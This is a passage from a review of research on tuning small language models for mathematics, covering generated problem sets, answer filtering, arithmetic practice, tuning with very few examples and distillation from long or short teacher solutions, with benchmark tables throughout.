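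Extra solutions still seem to help when there are no more problems to add. Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, tuned FlanT5 and GPT-2, older models with fewer than a billion parameters, on 6,961 GSM8K problems. They used either one human-written solution per problem or about 25 solutions per problem from Mistral-7B, a larger model. With the extra solutions, GSM8K accuracy rose from 12.9% to 22.4% for the largest FlanT5 model and from 7.9% to 21.4% for the medium-sized GPT-2. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because the models tuned on the larger set also received about five times as much training.

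Variety among the solutions matters most when a model gets several attempts. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024), an earlier set of 1.8 million examples, includes solutions in plain text and in code. When its developers favoured solutions with code, the tuned model did better with a single attempt but worse when the answer was chosen by a vote over several. They attribute the loss to less varied solutions, which is plausible because voting adds little when the attempts are all alike.

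Toshniwal and colleagues saw no sign that gains on MATH were levelling off at 14 million examples. For grade-school problems, the returns diminish sooner.

### Generated grade-school problems, and how filters lose the hard ones

Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) created the 12.3 million grade-school problems in *TinyGSM* by showing GPT-3.5 a GSM8K problem and asking for ten similar ones, each with a Python program that solves it. About a third of the problems contain irrelevant information. The set cost around $3,600 to generate. The tuned models also answered in Python, so the Python interpreter did the arithmetic.

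On GSM8K, a 125-million-parameter model reached 63.1% after tuning on this set, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model reached 74.3%. A 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 44.6% to 68.2%. When Liu and colleagues added a verifier of the same size to choose among 48 attempts, its score rose to 81.5%, higher than the 77.4% of GPT-3.5, which had written the training data. Training on two thirds of the data instead of one third added about 10 points, but the last third added very little.

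Liu and colleagues discarded programs that did not run, but they did not check the answers. They considered keeping only problems that GPT-3.5 answered consistently, but decided against it because those were only the easy ones. An early 350-million-parameter model that scored about 50% on GSM8K already solved more than 87% of the problems that would have passed this filter, so more of them would have taught it little.

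The same thing can happen in any set filtered by a vote. Suppose the model writing the solutions gets an easy problem right 90% of the time. On a hard problem, it is right 25% of the time and makes one particular mistake 30% of the time. With 32 attempts at each, the easy problem adds about 29 correct solutions to the set. On the hard problem, the mistake will usually win the vote and add about ten solutions with the same wrong answer. A stricter rule that drops problems without a clear majority would avoid the wrong solutions but lose the hard problem.

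Filtering by an answer key is safer, but it also favours easy problems. After this filtering, the GPT-written solutions in *MARIO* (2024) covered 98.3% of the GSM8K questions but only 71.8% of the MATH questions. Easy problems also have more correct solutions each, so Toshniwal and colleagues sample as evenly as possible across problems when they cut down a dataset.

The evidence that harder problems would help is indirect, because none of these experiments varies difficulty alone. Toshniwal and colleagues built new problems from GSM8K and MATH without asking for harder ones, and their model improved a great deal on those two tests but hardly at all on the AIME.

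Newer training sets for competition mathematics mostly contain long chains of thought from reasoning models. One example is OpenR1-Math-220k (2025), which contains solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and is cited in *Closing the Data Loop* (2026). For grade-school problems, ordinary post-training has largely made special training sets unnecessary. Qwen3-0.6B solves 73.7% of GSM8K in plain text without thinking mode, more than a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on TinyGSM solved with code in a single attempt. Researchers still use TinyGSM to test new designs, as in *SwaFlow* (2026), which uses it to tune flow language models that write a whole block of text at once instead of one token at a time.

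### Wrong answers and wrong steps

A solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and a filter that only checks answers will keep it. Toshniwal and colleagues tried four filters to remove such solutions from a set of 128,000 examples, using either a language model as a judge or a separate model that scores quality. The filters removed 6% to 12% of the examples. The tuned model scored 43.6% on held-out MATH problems without filtering and between 43.0% and 43.8% with it, depending on the filter. When the researchers read 20 of the removed solutions, about 60% were wrong, so the filters also removed many sound ones.

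They then deliberately added errors. In sets of at least 256,000 examples, the model lost little or no accuracy when up to 20% of the solutions had a wrong answer. It also did well when 40% of the solutions belonged to a different problem. The errors probably differ from one example to the next while the correct steps follow common patterns, so the model mostly learns the patterns.

This result comes from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on short solutions, and none of these studies repeated it on a small model. Errors may also do more harm when they are frequent. The same model scored 30.1% after training on solutions from its own base version and 37.9% after training on solutions from the 405-billion-parameter model, with the same problems and the same number of solutions per problem. Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that more of the weaker model's right answers came from bad reasoning.

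### Arithmetic practice

Very small models often set up a problem correctly and then miscalculate. In one GSM8K problem, a man buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than that. The large FlanT5 model wrote that 6 + 38 = 42, so its final answer was wrong.

Gangwar and colleagues used a program to generate 1.3 million arithmetic exercises, including fractions and percentages, with numbers of up to seven digits. They tuned FlanT5 and GPT-2 on these for two passes, then on GSM8K. With the larger GSM8K set, which had about 25 solutions per problem, all five models gained between 3.9 and 5.3 points on the GSM8K test. With the human-written solutions alone, the two FlanT5 models gained 2.8 and 4.2 points, but the two larger GPT-2 models lost 0.5 and 1.4. Gangwar and colleagues think the exercises made GPT-2 so specialised in arithmetic that a small set could not readapt it.

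The gains were much larger on MultiArith, a test of simpler word problems, where arithmetic practice raised the large FlanT5 model's score from 45.0% to 73.3%. Calculation was a weakness, but the same model still failed 72% of GSM8K problems after the practice.

The order of the steps can make arithmetic easier to learn. In the usual school method for adding 47 and 38, a child starts with the units, but a language model normally writes the tens digit first. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) used GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right. They turned its steps into sentences and trained an 86-million-parameter model on them from scratch. It solved over 80% of new arithmetic problems similar to those it had trained on. Late in training, it also began to recall some intermediate results without working them out step by step.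 This shows that a tiny model can learn to calculate, but solving word problems takes much more than calculation.

A team at Amazon makes a bolder claim for arithmetic. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, argue that 700 elementary exercises can improve reasoning in general. A typical exercise asks for the value of −(−(50 + 92) × 47 − 30) + 4 − 2. Their method, R3, works like this:

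1. The model solves an exercise step by step. If the answer and its format are both right, it moves on to the next one.
2. Otherwise a much stronger teacher model lists the errors and rewrites the solution. If the rewritten version is still wrong, the teacher tries again, with at most five attempts in the main set-up.
3. The model trains on the pair of solutions with direct preference optimization, which makes the better solution more likely relative to the worse one.
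4. A final stage of ordinary supervised tuning uses the successful solutions.

All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so none counts as small here. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores in percent. The AMC and AIME scores are pass@10. The last column comes from a control in which the researchers replaced the exercises with 350 formal logic problems that involved no calculation.

| Test | Before | R3, Nova Premier as teacher | R3, DeepSeek-R1 as teacher | R3 on logic, Nova Premier as teacher |
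|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.1 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| MATH-500 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 57.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 13.3 |

The 5-point gain on GSM8K is well beyond chance. The gains on MATH-500 are about one standard error. On the AIME, three of the four changes are losses, and the one gain, from 20% to 30% in 2025, amounts to three problems. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that gain in their summary, but it appeared with only one of the two teachers. The logic problems produced about half the gain on GSM8K, so some of the improvement is unrelated to arithmetic.

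Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rises far more, from 6.0% to about 72%, but most of that gain comes from formatting. Before training, the model often failed to put its reasoning and answer between the required markers, and the grader counted those answers as wrong.

### Tuning a model with half a billion parameters

Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Study into 0.5B Reasoning Language Models*, measured the separate effects of supervised tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning used GSM8K's roughly 7,000 training problems, and distillation used a larger model's solutions to GSM8K problems. In reinforcement learning, the model earned one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, and lost a point for each failure.

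Scores in the table are percentages. A dash means that training broke down or, for the untrained base model, that the evaluators could not extract answers.

| Further training | Instruct, GSM8K | Instruct, MATH-500 | Base, GSM8K | Base, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 31.4 | – | – |
| Supervised tuning | 30.9 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 9.2 |
| Distillation | 42.3 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 32.4 | 34.2 | 23.6 |
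| Supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 13.8 | – | – |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | – | – | 29.6 | 10.6 |

Supervised tuning on GSM8K lowered the instruction-tuned model's GSM8K score by nearly 15 points and its MATH-500 score by more than half. Reinforcement learning afterwards returned the GSM8K score to exactly its starting value, but the MATH-500 score hardly recovered. Reinforcement learning alone raised the GSM8K score by 8.5 points and the MATH-500 score by 1 point. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern after reinforcement learning on the same model in their DURIT experiments.

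The likely explanation is that Alibaba had already tuned the instruct version on far more mathematics, and four passes through 7,000 easy problems overwrote some of what it had learned. Reinforcement learning disturbs the model less because the model learns from solutions it wrote itself. The learning rate may also have been too high, and Zhuang and colleagues do not report trying other rates for full tuning.

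Supervised tuning can work at this size, since Liu and colleagues tuned a model a quarter as large to score 63.1% on GSM8K. But they used more than a thousand times as many problems and let the model answer in code.

### How few examples are enough

Two 2025 papers, LIMO and s1, argue that a small set of excellent examples can replace a huge tuning set. LIMO used 817 examples and s1 used 1,000, all hard problems with long solutions. LIMO argues that a strong model has already learned the mathematics in pretraining and only needs examples of how to use it. Both papers tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been through ordinary post-training.

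Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, took the idea much further and tuned base models on just 10 worked solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five tests rose from 37.8% to 64.0%. On MATH-500 it scored 81.2%, close to the fully instruction-tuned version's 83.2%. Across five random sets of 10 examples, the MATH-500 score varied by less than a point either way.

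Ten examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so Yang and colleagues damaged the examples to find out what the model was learning from them. The averages over the same five tests were:

- 62.6% when the solutions had wrong answers;
- 52.4% when the steps were out of order;
- 51.6% when the text contained garbled characters;
- 46.7% when the solutions belonged to other problems;
- 8.3% when the examples gave only answers, with no steps.

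Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from learning the format of a step-by-step solution. This fits the view that tuning draws out ability the model already has. Content still mattered somewhat, since solutions to the wrong problems lowered the MATH-500 score from 54.2% to 48.4%.

They also increased the number of examples for each test from 2 to 2,500. The average over four tests rose from 62.4% with 2 examples to 65.3% with 10, but never exceeded 64.2% with more than 10. Zeng, Huang and colleagues likewise found that the same base model needs little supervised data. After reinforcement learning on 8,000 problems, with no supervised tuning, it matched or beat models that had used 230,000 to 7.3 million supervised examples.

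But other base models gained much less from the 10 examples. The table shows averages over six tests, in percent. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote all the examples. The last column is the share of the gap between the base and instruction-tuned versions that the 10 examples closed.

| Model | Base | After 10 examples | Instruction-tuned version | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.1 | 46.9 | 57.2 | 69 |
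| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 68 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.6 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 50.3 | 62.5 | 25 |

Model family matters more than size here. Every Qwen model gained at least 4 points, and the other three gained between 0.2 and 7.6. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to weak base models, but DeepSeek-Math-7B was pretrained on a lot of mathematics. Its scores on four of the six tests changed by less than a tenth of a point, so the training may have been too light to alter the model.

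The difference between base models probably also explains why Toshniwal and colleagues kept seeing gains up to 14 million examples, while Yang and colleagues saw none beyond 10 examples. Toshniwal and colleagues tuned a Llama model, which had seen much less mathematics. They note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had trained on more than a trillion tokens of generated mathematics. A Qwen2.5-Math model needs few tuning examples because it has already trained on a very large number of them.

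LIMO and s1 support their claim with 32-billion-parameter models. A much weaker version of it holds at 1.5 billion parameters, where training on 10 examples raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 from 35.4% to 71.8%. However, the model reached only 48.1% on GSM8K, compared with 85.1% for its instruction-tuned version. At half a billion parameters, training on 7,000 ordinary examples made the model worse. Yang and colleagues left out the AIME because it has too few problems, and none of these experiments shows a model with up to 4 billion parameters learning to solve AIME problems from a thousand examples or fewer. Training on the s1 examples can even make a model worse, as it did in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*.

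## Learning from a stronger model's solutions

A small model can learn to solve AIME problems from supervised tuning alone if a much stronger model wrote the solutions and there are enough of them. NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenReasoning-1.5B solves 55.5% of the 2024 AIME in a single attempt, according to *OpenReasoning*. It learned from 5 million long solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters. But similar models often get worse when tuned on a few thousand long solutions. The cause could be the size of the model or the amount of data.

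### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation usually needs only the text of the teacher's solutions. The teacher solves a set of problems, and the developers discard solutions with a wrong final answer and tune the student on the rest, using the same loss as in ordinary instruction tuning.

The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities. At every position in a solution, the teacher gives a probability to each possible next token, and the student learns to match the whole list. Suppose a solution to the greengrocer's problem begins "The crates hold", and the teacher gives "6" a probability of 0.6, "120" 0.3 and "a" 0.1. If the written solution continues with "6", a student that learns from the text gets only that token as its target. A student that matches probabilities also learns that "120" would have been a good continuation. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

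KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log (p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. If the student gives the three tokens 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 0.13, and it reaches zero when the lists agree.

The two methods are closely related. If the teacher wrote the same solution many times, "6" and "120" would appear in proportion to their probabilities, so a student learning from the text would, on average, be trained towards the same list. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) give two reasons why most developers use written solutions instead of probabilities. Companies often don't release their proprietary models' probabilities, and models from different families divide text into different tokens, so their lists don't contain the same entries.

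In both methods, as in ordinary instruction tuning, the student trains on text that it did not write but has to continue its own text in a test. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training the student on its own solutions. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes a common version. The student writes a solution, and the teacher computes the probability that it would have given to each token. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower. The strength of the push on a token y is

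A = −clip(log q(y) − log p(y), −1, 1),

where clip cuts off values outside the range from −1 to 1. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher 0.4, A is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the difference in logarithms is 2.3, so A is −1. No program checks the final answer, and the teacher's probabilities are the only signal.

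Averaged over the student's own text, this procedure reduces KL(q ‖ p), called the reverse KL divergence because the student's probabilities come first. It penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability, but hardly at all for leaving out some of what the teacher might write. The student therefore tends to settle on a few continuations to which the teacher gives high probability. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduces variety, and that the training signal is unstable where the teacher is uncertain. The paper's method adds the ordinary KL divergence at those points. Compared with earlier on-policy methods, it raised pass@8 across six mathematics tests by 1.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, 2.4 for the 1.7-billion-parameter version and 5.1 for the 4-billion-parameter version.

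A larger teacher isn't strictly necessary. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one model is both student and teacher. It writes a solution from the problem alone, then scores that solution with the reference solution in its prompt.

### Long solutions against short ones

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, compared long and short solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH as training data. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote the long solutions, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. The researchers kept the problems that both teachers solved, then fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned students on each set of solutions. They averaged the scores over MATH, GSM8K, the 2023 AMC, the 2024 AIME and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The table shows the results in percent.

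| Student | Average, long | Average, short | AIME 2024, long | AIME 2024, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
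| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and all five larger ones did better with long solutions. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They suspect that small students know too little mathematics to follow long chains of reasoning. Part of their evidence is that the gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which has specialised mathematical training, than for the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model.

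The average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as GSM8K's 1,319, so one AIME problem moves it by 0.7 points, which is more than the difference for Llama-3.2-3B. The loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B is much more certain, because long solutions lowered its score by 10.7 points on MATH's 5,000 test problems and by 7.9 on GSM8K. Most of the 32-billion-parameter student's 13.7-point gain comes from solving nine more problems on each of the AIME and the AMC, although it also gained 13 points on OlympiadBench's 675 problems and 2.4 on MATH.

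Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison between a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The three smallest students did better with the small teacher, but only by 0.8 to 3.5 points, and most of the 3.5-point difference comes from five AMC problems. The evidence against strong teachers is therefore weaker than the evidence against long chains.

To see what tuning on long chains changes, the researchers checked how highly the untuned 3-billion-parameter student ranked each token that the tuned student wrote at the same point. The ranks shifted most for words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". In one problem, the tuned student had to find the largest y for which x² + y² = 14x + 48y. It completed the squares, found a circle with centre (7, 24) and radius 25, and got the right answer, 49. It then derived the circle again and confirmed 49 several times before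 it stopped. The shift in words doesn't show that the student learned no mathematics, because the numbers and symbols in a derivation are mostly predictable once it is under way, so a change in style will show up more clearly in the ranks.

Tuning on a mixture of short and long solutions worked better than tuning on either kind alone. With one long solution for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short solutions alone and 40.3% for long ones alone. After tuning on the mixture, the model wrote solutions averaging about 1,250 tokens, compared with 580 after tuning on short solutions and 3,380 after tuning on long ones. On the AIME, it got three of 30 answers right whether tuned on the mixture or on short solutions alone.

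### The untuned student as a baseline

Li and colleagues compared tuned students only with one another. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment for the six Qwen2.5 students, using the published data and code, and added the scores of the untuned students. In most cases tuning had lowered the student's score, so the comparison of long and short solutions mostly showed how much each kind lowered it.

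Their proposed explanations include forgetting, a mismatch between the teacher's style and the student's, and the possibility that the student's original tuning data was better than the teacher's solutions. They found that students declined less when training updated their parameters fewer times, which suggests that part of the problem is too much training on a narrow set of data. The half-billion-parameter model that got worse after tuning on GSM8K fits the same pattern.

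The gain from mixing is in doubt because the original code used larger batches for the mixed set, so the student received a tenth as many updates as the students tuned on one kind of solution. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used equally large batches for solutions from the large teacher alone, the result matched or beat the mixture. They tested a 7-billion-parameter student and a mixture of large-teacher and small-teacher solutions, so mixing long and short solutions may still have contributed to the 3-billion-parameter student's 45.9%.

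They also object to keeping only the problems that both teachers solve, which left 5,383 of the 7,500 problems for the long and short solutions. The filter makes sense for comparing styles of reasoning, because it trains both students on the same problems. But it discards every problem that only the stronger teacher can solve, and a developer would normally keep those. Many of them are hard, and they account for a large part of the benefit of using a stronger teacher.

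Kajitsuka and colleagues got better results when they removed the filter, but on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks such as sorting words and adding missing closing brackets, rather than on mathematics. They chose 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the untuned students by more than 30 points on average, and none of the mathematics tests met that threshold. On the bracket task, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 training examples and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49. Students of the larger teacher did as well or better at every size, but this advantage largely disappeared with the filter.

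Even there, part of the learnability gap remained. On eight of the 11 tasks where distillation from the large and small teachers helped, the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. They did better with short solutions than with long ones on only two of ten tasks. This is roughly the reverse of the mathematics results, where solution length mattered more than teacher size. Each task had only about 100 test questions, so the counts are rough.

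### A few thousand solutions or a few million

Li and colleagues' training set is tiny compared with those used for the best small distilled models. *Through the Valley* (2025) covers some of the sizes in between, with nine instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 long solutions. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) summarise its main finding: training on even a few long solutions sharply lowers small models' scores, and adding more makes up the whole loss only in larger models.

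The 1.5-billion-parameter models in the next table all learned from long solutions by supervised tuning alone. The first row is Li and colleagues' student model. Its score comes from one attempt per problem, while the other three scores, as listed by Luo and colleagues, are averages over many attempts. A dash means the researchers did not report a score.

| Model | Solutions in the set | Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
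|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, long solutions | 5,383 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 28.8 | 21.8 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | 52.0 | 41.7 |
| OpenReasoning-1.5B | 5 million | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 55.5 | 45.6 |

The set sizes come from the models' developers, except for DeepSeek's. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) lists 800,000 examples for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's model, and the 1.5-billion version presumably used the same set. The sets for OpenThinker3 and OpenReasoning also include programming and science, so they contain fewer mathematical solutions than the table suggests.

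The most useful comparison comes from OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker3-1.5B*, which describes a model of the same name trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model that scored zero on the AIME in the experiment by Li and colleagues. After training on more than 200 times as many long solutions, written by a later model in the same series as the original teacher, the new model solved about half of the exam. A student with 1.5 billion parameters can therefore learn from long solutions, so its size does not explain the failure with a few thousand of them.

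The number of training solutions doesn't fully explain the scores either. OpenThinker3 was trained on 1.5 times as many solutions as DeepSeek's model and scored 23 points higher. OpenReasoning was trained on four times as many as OpenThinker3 and scored 3.5 points higher, a difference of about one problem. The starting model is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek's low score, because DeepSeek began with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained on far more mathematics than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model.

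The teacher and the choice of problems probably account for some of the difference. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on a 7-billion-parameter student, most of them with 31,600 examples each, and found QwQ-32B to be a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though it scores lower on the tests. Selecting problems from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many, and checking the teacher's answers made no significant difference. Their successive 7-billion-parameter models scored 14.3% on the 2024 AIME with 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with 1 million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The last step added relatively few examples but changed the teacher and the selection of problems, and the score rose by about 8 points.

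Specialising in mathematics may also help. According to *OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B*, a summary on a model-hosting site, another 1.5-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA scored 61.6% on the 2024 AIME after tuning only on mathematical solutions.

Luo and colleagues provide better evidence on how the number of solutions affects scores. When they increased the training set for one 8-billion-parameter model from 2,000 to 300,000 solutions with code, its score after supervised tuning rose from 27.2% to 78.4% on the 2024 AIME and from 21.1% to 72.2% on the 2025 AIME. No comparable series of experiments tests a small model on sets ranging from a few thousand to several million solutions.

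Model size matters more once data is plentiful. NVIDIA tuned models of four sizes with the same method. On the 2024 AIME, they scored 55.5% at 1.5 billion parameters, 84.7% at 7 billion, 87.8% at 14 billion and 89.2% at 32 billion. On the harder HMMT, they scored 31.5%, 63.5%, 71.2% and 73.8%. Most of the gain came between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so a small student scores much lower even with 5 million solutions to learn from.

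Some of the smaller models' errors come from unreliability. When NVIDIA sampled 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 55.5% to 76.7%. On about a fifth of the exam, the model's most common answer was right even though single attempts often missed it. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less, from 84.7% to 93.3%, but it had less room to improve.

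### Cutting the teacher's solutions to fit the student

If long chains overload a student, developers could keep only the useful part. Teachers often reach the key steps early and spend the rest of the text checking and doubting. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, let the student decide where to cut. Their method, P-ALIGN, has four steps:

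1. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long solution, and a program splits it into sentences.
2. The student reads the first half and judges whether it contains enough information to solve the problem. If so, the program tries a shorter opening, and otherwise a longer one, halving the range each time. A solution of 200 sentences takes about eight judgements.
3. The student receives the shortest opening that it judged sufficient and writes the rest of the solution itself.
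4. The researchers keep the combined solution if its answer is right, and tune the student on it.

The experiments used the s1 problems, about 1,000 of them, and student models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows average scores, in percent, across the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the AMC 12 and MATH-500, with one attempt per problem.

| Student | Untuned | Full teacher solutions | P-ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
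| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 36.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5 | 48.3 | 51.1 |

Tuning on the full solutions didn't make these students worse, unlike most of the tunings that Kajitsuka and colleagues tested. P-ALIGN scored about 3 to 4 points higher than tuning on full solutions. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter student solved three problems before tuning, three after tuning on full solutions and five with P-ALIGN, a small improvement in absolute terms. Because the student writes the end of each solution, part of the training text is already in its own style, which may matter as much as the shorter length. Liu and colleagues did not test a small model. A half-billion-parameter student may also misjudge whether an opening is sufficient, which would leave it without a step it needs.

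### Where a student stores long reasoning

Kim and colleagues examined the effect of long chains on the student's parameters. They tuned three students, each with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The additional parameters change each layer along only 16 directions, so researchers can compare the tuned students.

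One study varied how much the teacher reasoned by averaging the parameters of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in six different proportions. As the short-answer model's share rose, the teacher abruptly stopped writing long chains of reasoning. The study repeated this for three pairs of models and tuned each student on about 1,000 to 2,300 MATH problems that every version of the teacher had solved.

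Students whose teachers still wrote long chains shared 5 to 8 of the 16 directions. When Kim and colleagues removed these directions from students tuned on the longest chains, words such as "wait" and "recheck" appeared at most 10% as often as before, for every combination of teacher and student. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the average solution shrank from 4,820 tokens to 1,075, and the score rose from 13.9% to 24.7%. The untuned students had scored 26.9%, so removing the directions recovered most of the score lost in tuning.

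Adding the directions back was less successful. When Kim and colleagues added them at double strength to students tuned on short answers, the students began to write "wait" often, as in long reasoning, but most of their solutions never finished.

The shared directions probably do not store reasoning specifically. With one pair of teachers, removing the shared directions left 3% of the reflective words, and removing random parts of the tuning of the same size left 4%. With the other two pairs, the random removal left 24% and 29%, so the shared directions mattered more there. Reasoning is also hard to separate from length, because the teachers' solutions got shorter as they stopped reflecting, and only one pair allows a partial separation.

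The students were also in the range where long chains do harm. They scored below their untuned versions in 41 of the 54 combinations of teacher pair, student and proportion. The experiment therefore helps explain why training on a small amount of long-chain data fails, but doesn't show what OpenThinker3 or OpenReasoning learned from millions of solutions.

### On-policy distillation of small students

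In on-policy distillation, the student never has to imitate a long chain of reasoning it could not have written. *Solving Without Stopping* tests whether this is enough, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3 students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. Some students answered directly, while others reasoned at length first, after learning the format from 5,878 short solutions. The table shows averages over the 2026 AIME, the 2023 AMC and 200 GSM8K problems, in percent. Pass@n is pass@k with 48 attempts at each problem, or 32 on GSM8K.

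| Student | Long reasoning | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@n before | Pass@n after | Teacher's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no | 42.7 | 54.9 | 73.6 | 79.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | no | 29.4 | 44.0 | 64.6 | 72.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | no | 4.8 | 32.8 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 53.2 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | yes | 35.8 | 39.2 | 66.4 | 62.8 | 85.7 |
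| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 23.8 | 29.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 85.7 |

Every student improved on a single attempt, but none reached the share of problems it had solved at least once before distillation. That limit is generous because it counts any problem solved even once in 48 attempts. At most an eighth of each student's gain came from problems it had never solved before distillation, so on-policy distillation mostly made students more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, as the first position on instruction tuning would predict.

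The 4-billion-parameter student on the 2026 AIME is an exception. When it reasoned at length, the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 40% to 70% (from 12 problems to 21). It may already have been able to solve some of the nine new ones, but too rarely to succeed in 48 attempts.

The smaller students gained much less when they reasoned at length because they became less likely to end their reasoning. Within the first ten training steps, the share of solutions in which the student ended its reasoning fell from 62% to 21% at 4 billion parameters, from 45% to 13% at 1.7 billion and from 58% to 11% at 0.6 billion. The scores partly allow for this, because they count a solution as correct if any answer the student marks as final is right, even if the student keeps writing.

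The training signal explains why they did not recover. A student learns to stop only if the teacher gives a high probability to the marker that ends the reasoning. The teacher usually did so where a student had stopped. But along a typical solution that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability for the marker never rose above about one in ten million. Training therefore preserved some of the students' existing stops, mainly those after a right answer, and didn't teach new ones. Before distillation, 52% of the 4-billion student's stops came after a right answer, compared with 13% of the 1.7-billion student's and 4% of the 0.6-billion student's, so the smallest student had almost no stops worth preserving. The right value often appeared early in its unfinished solutions, but the student did not mark it as the answer and kept writing.

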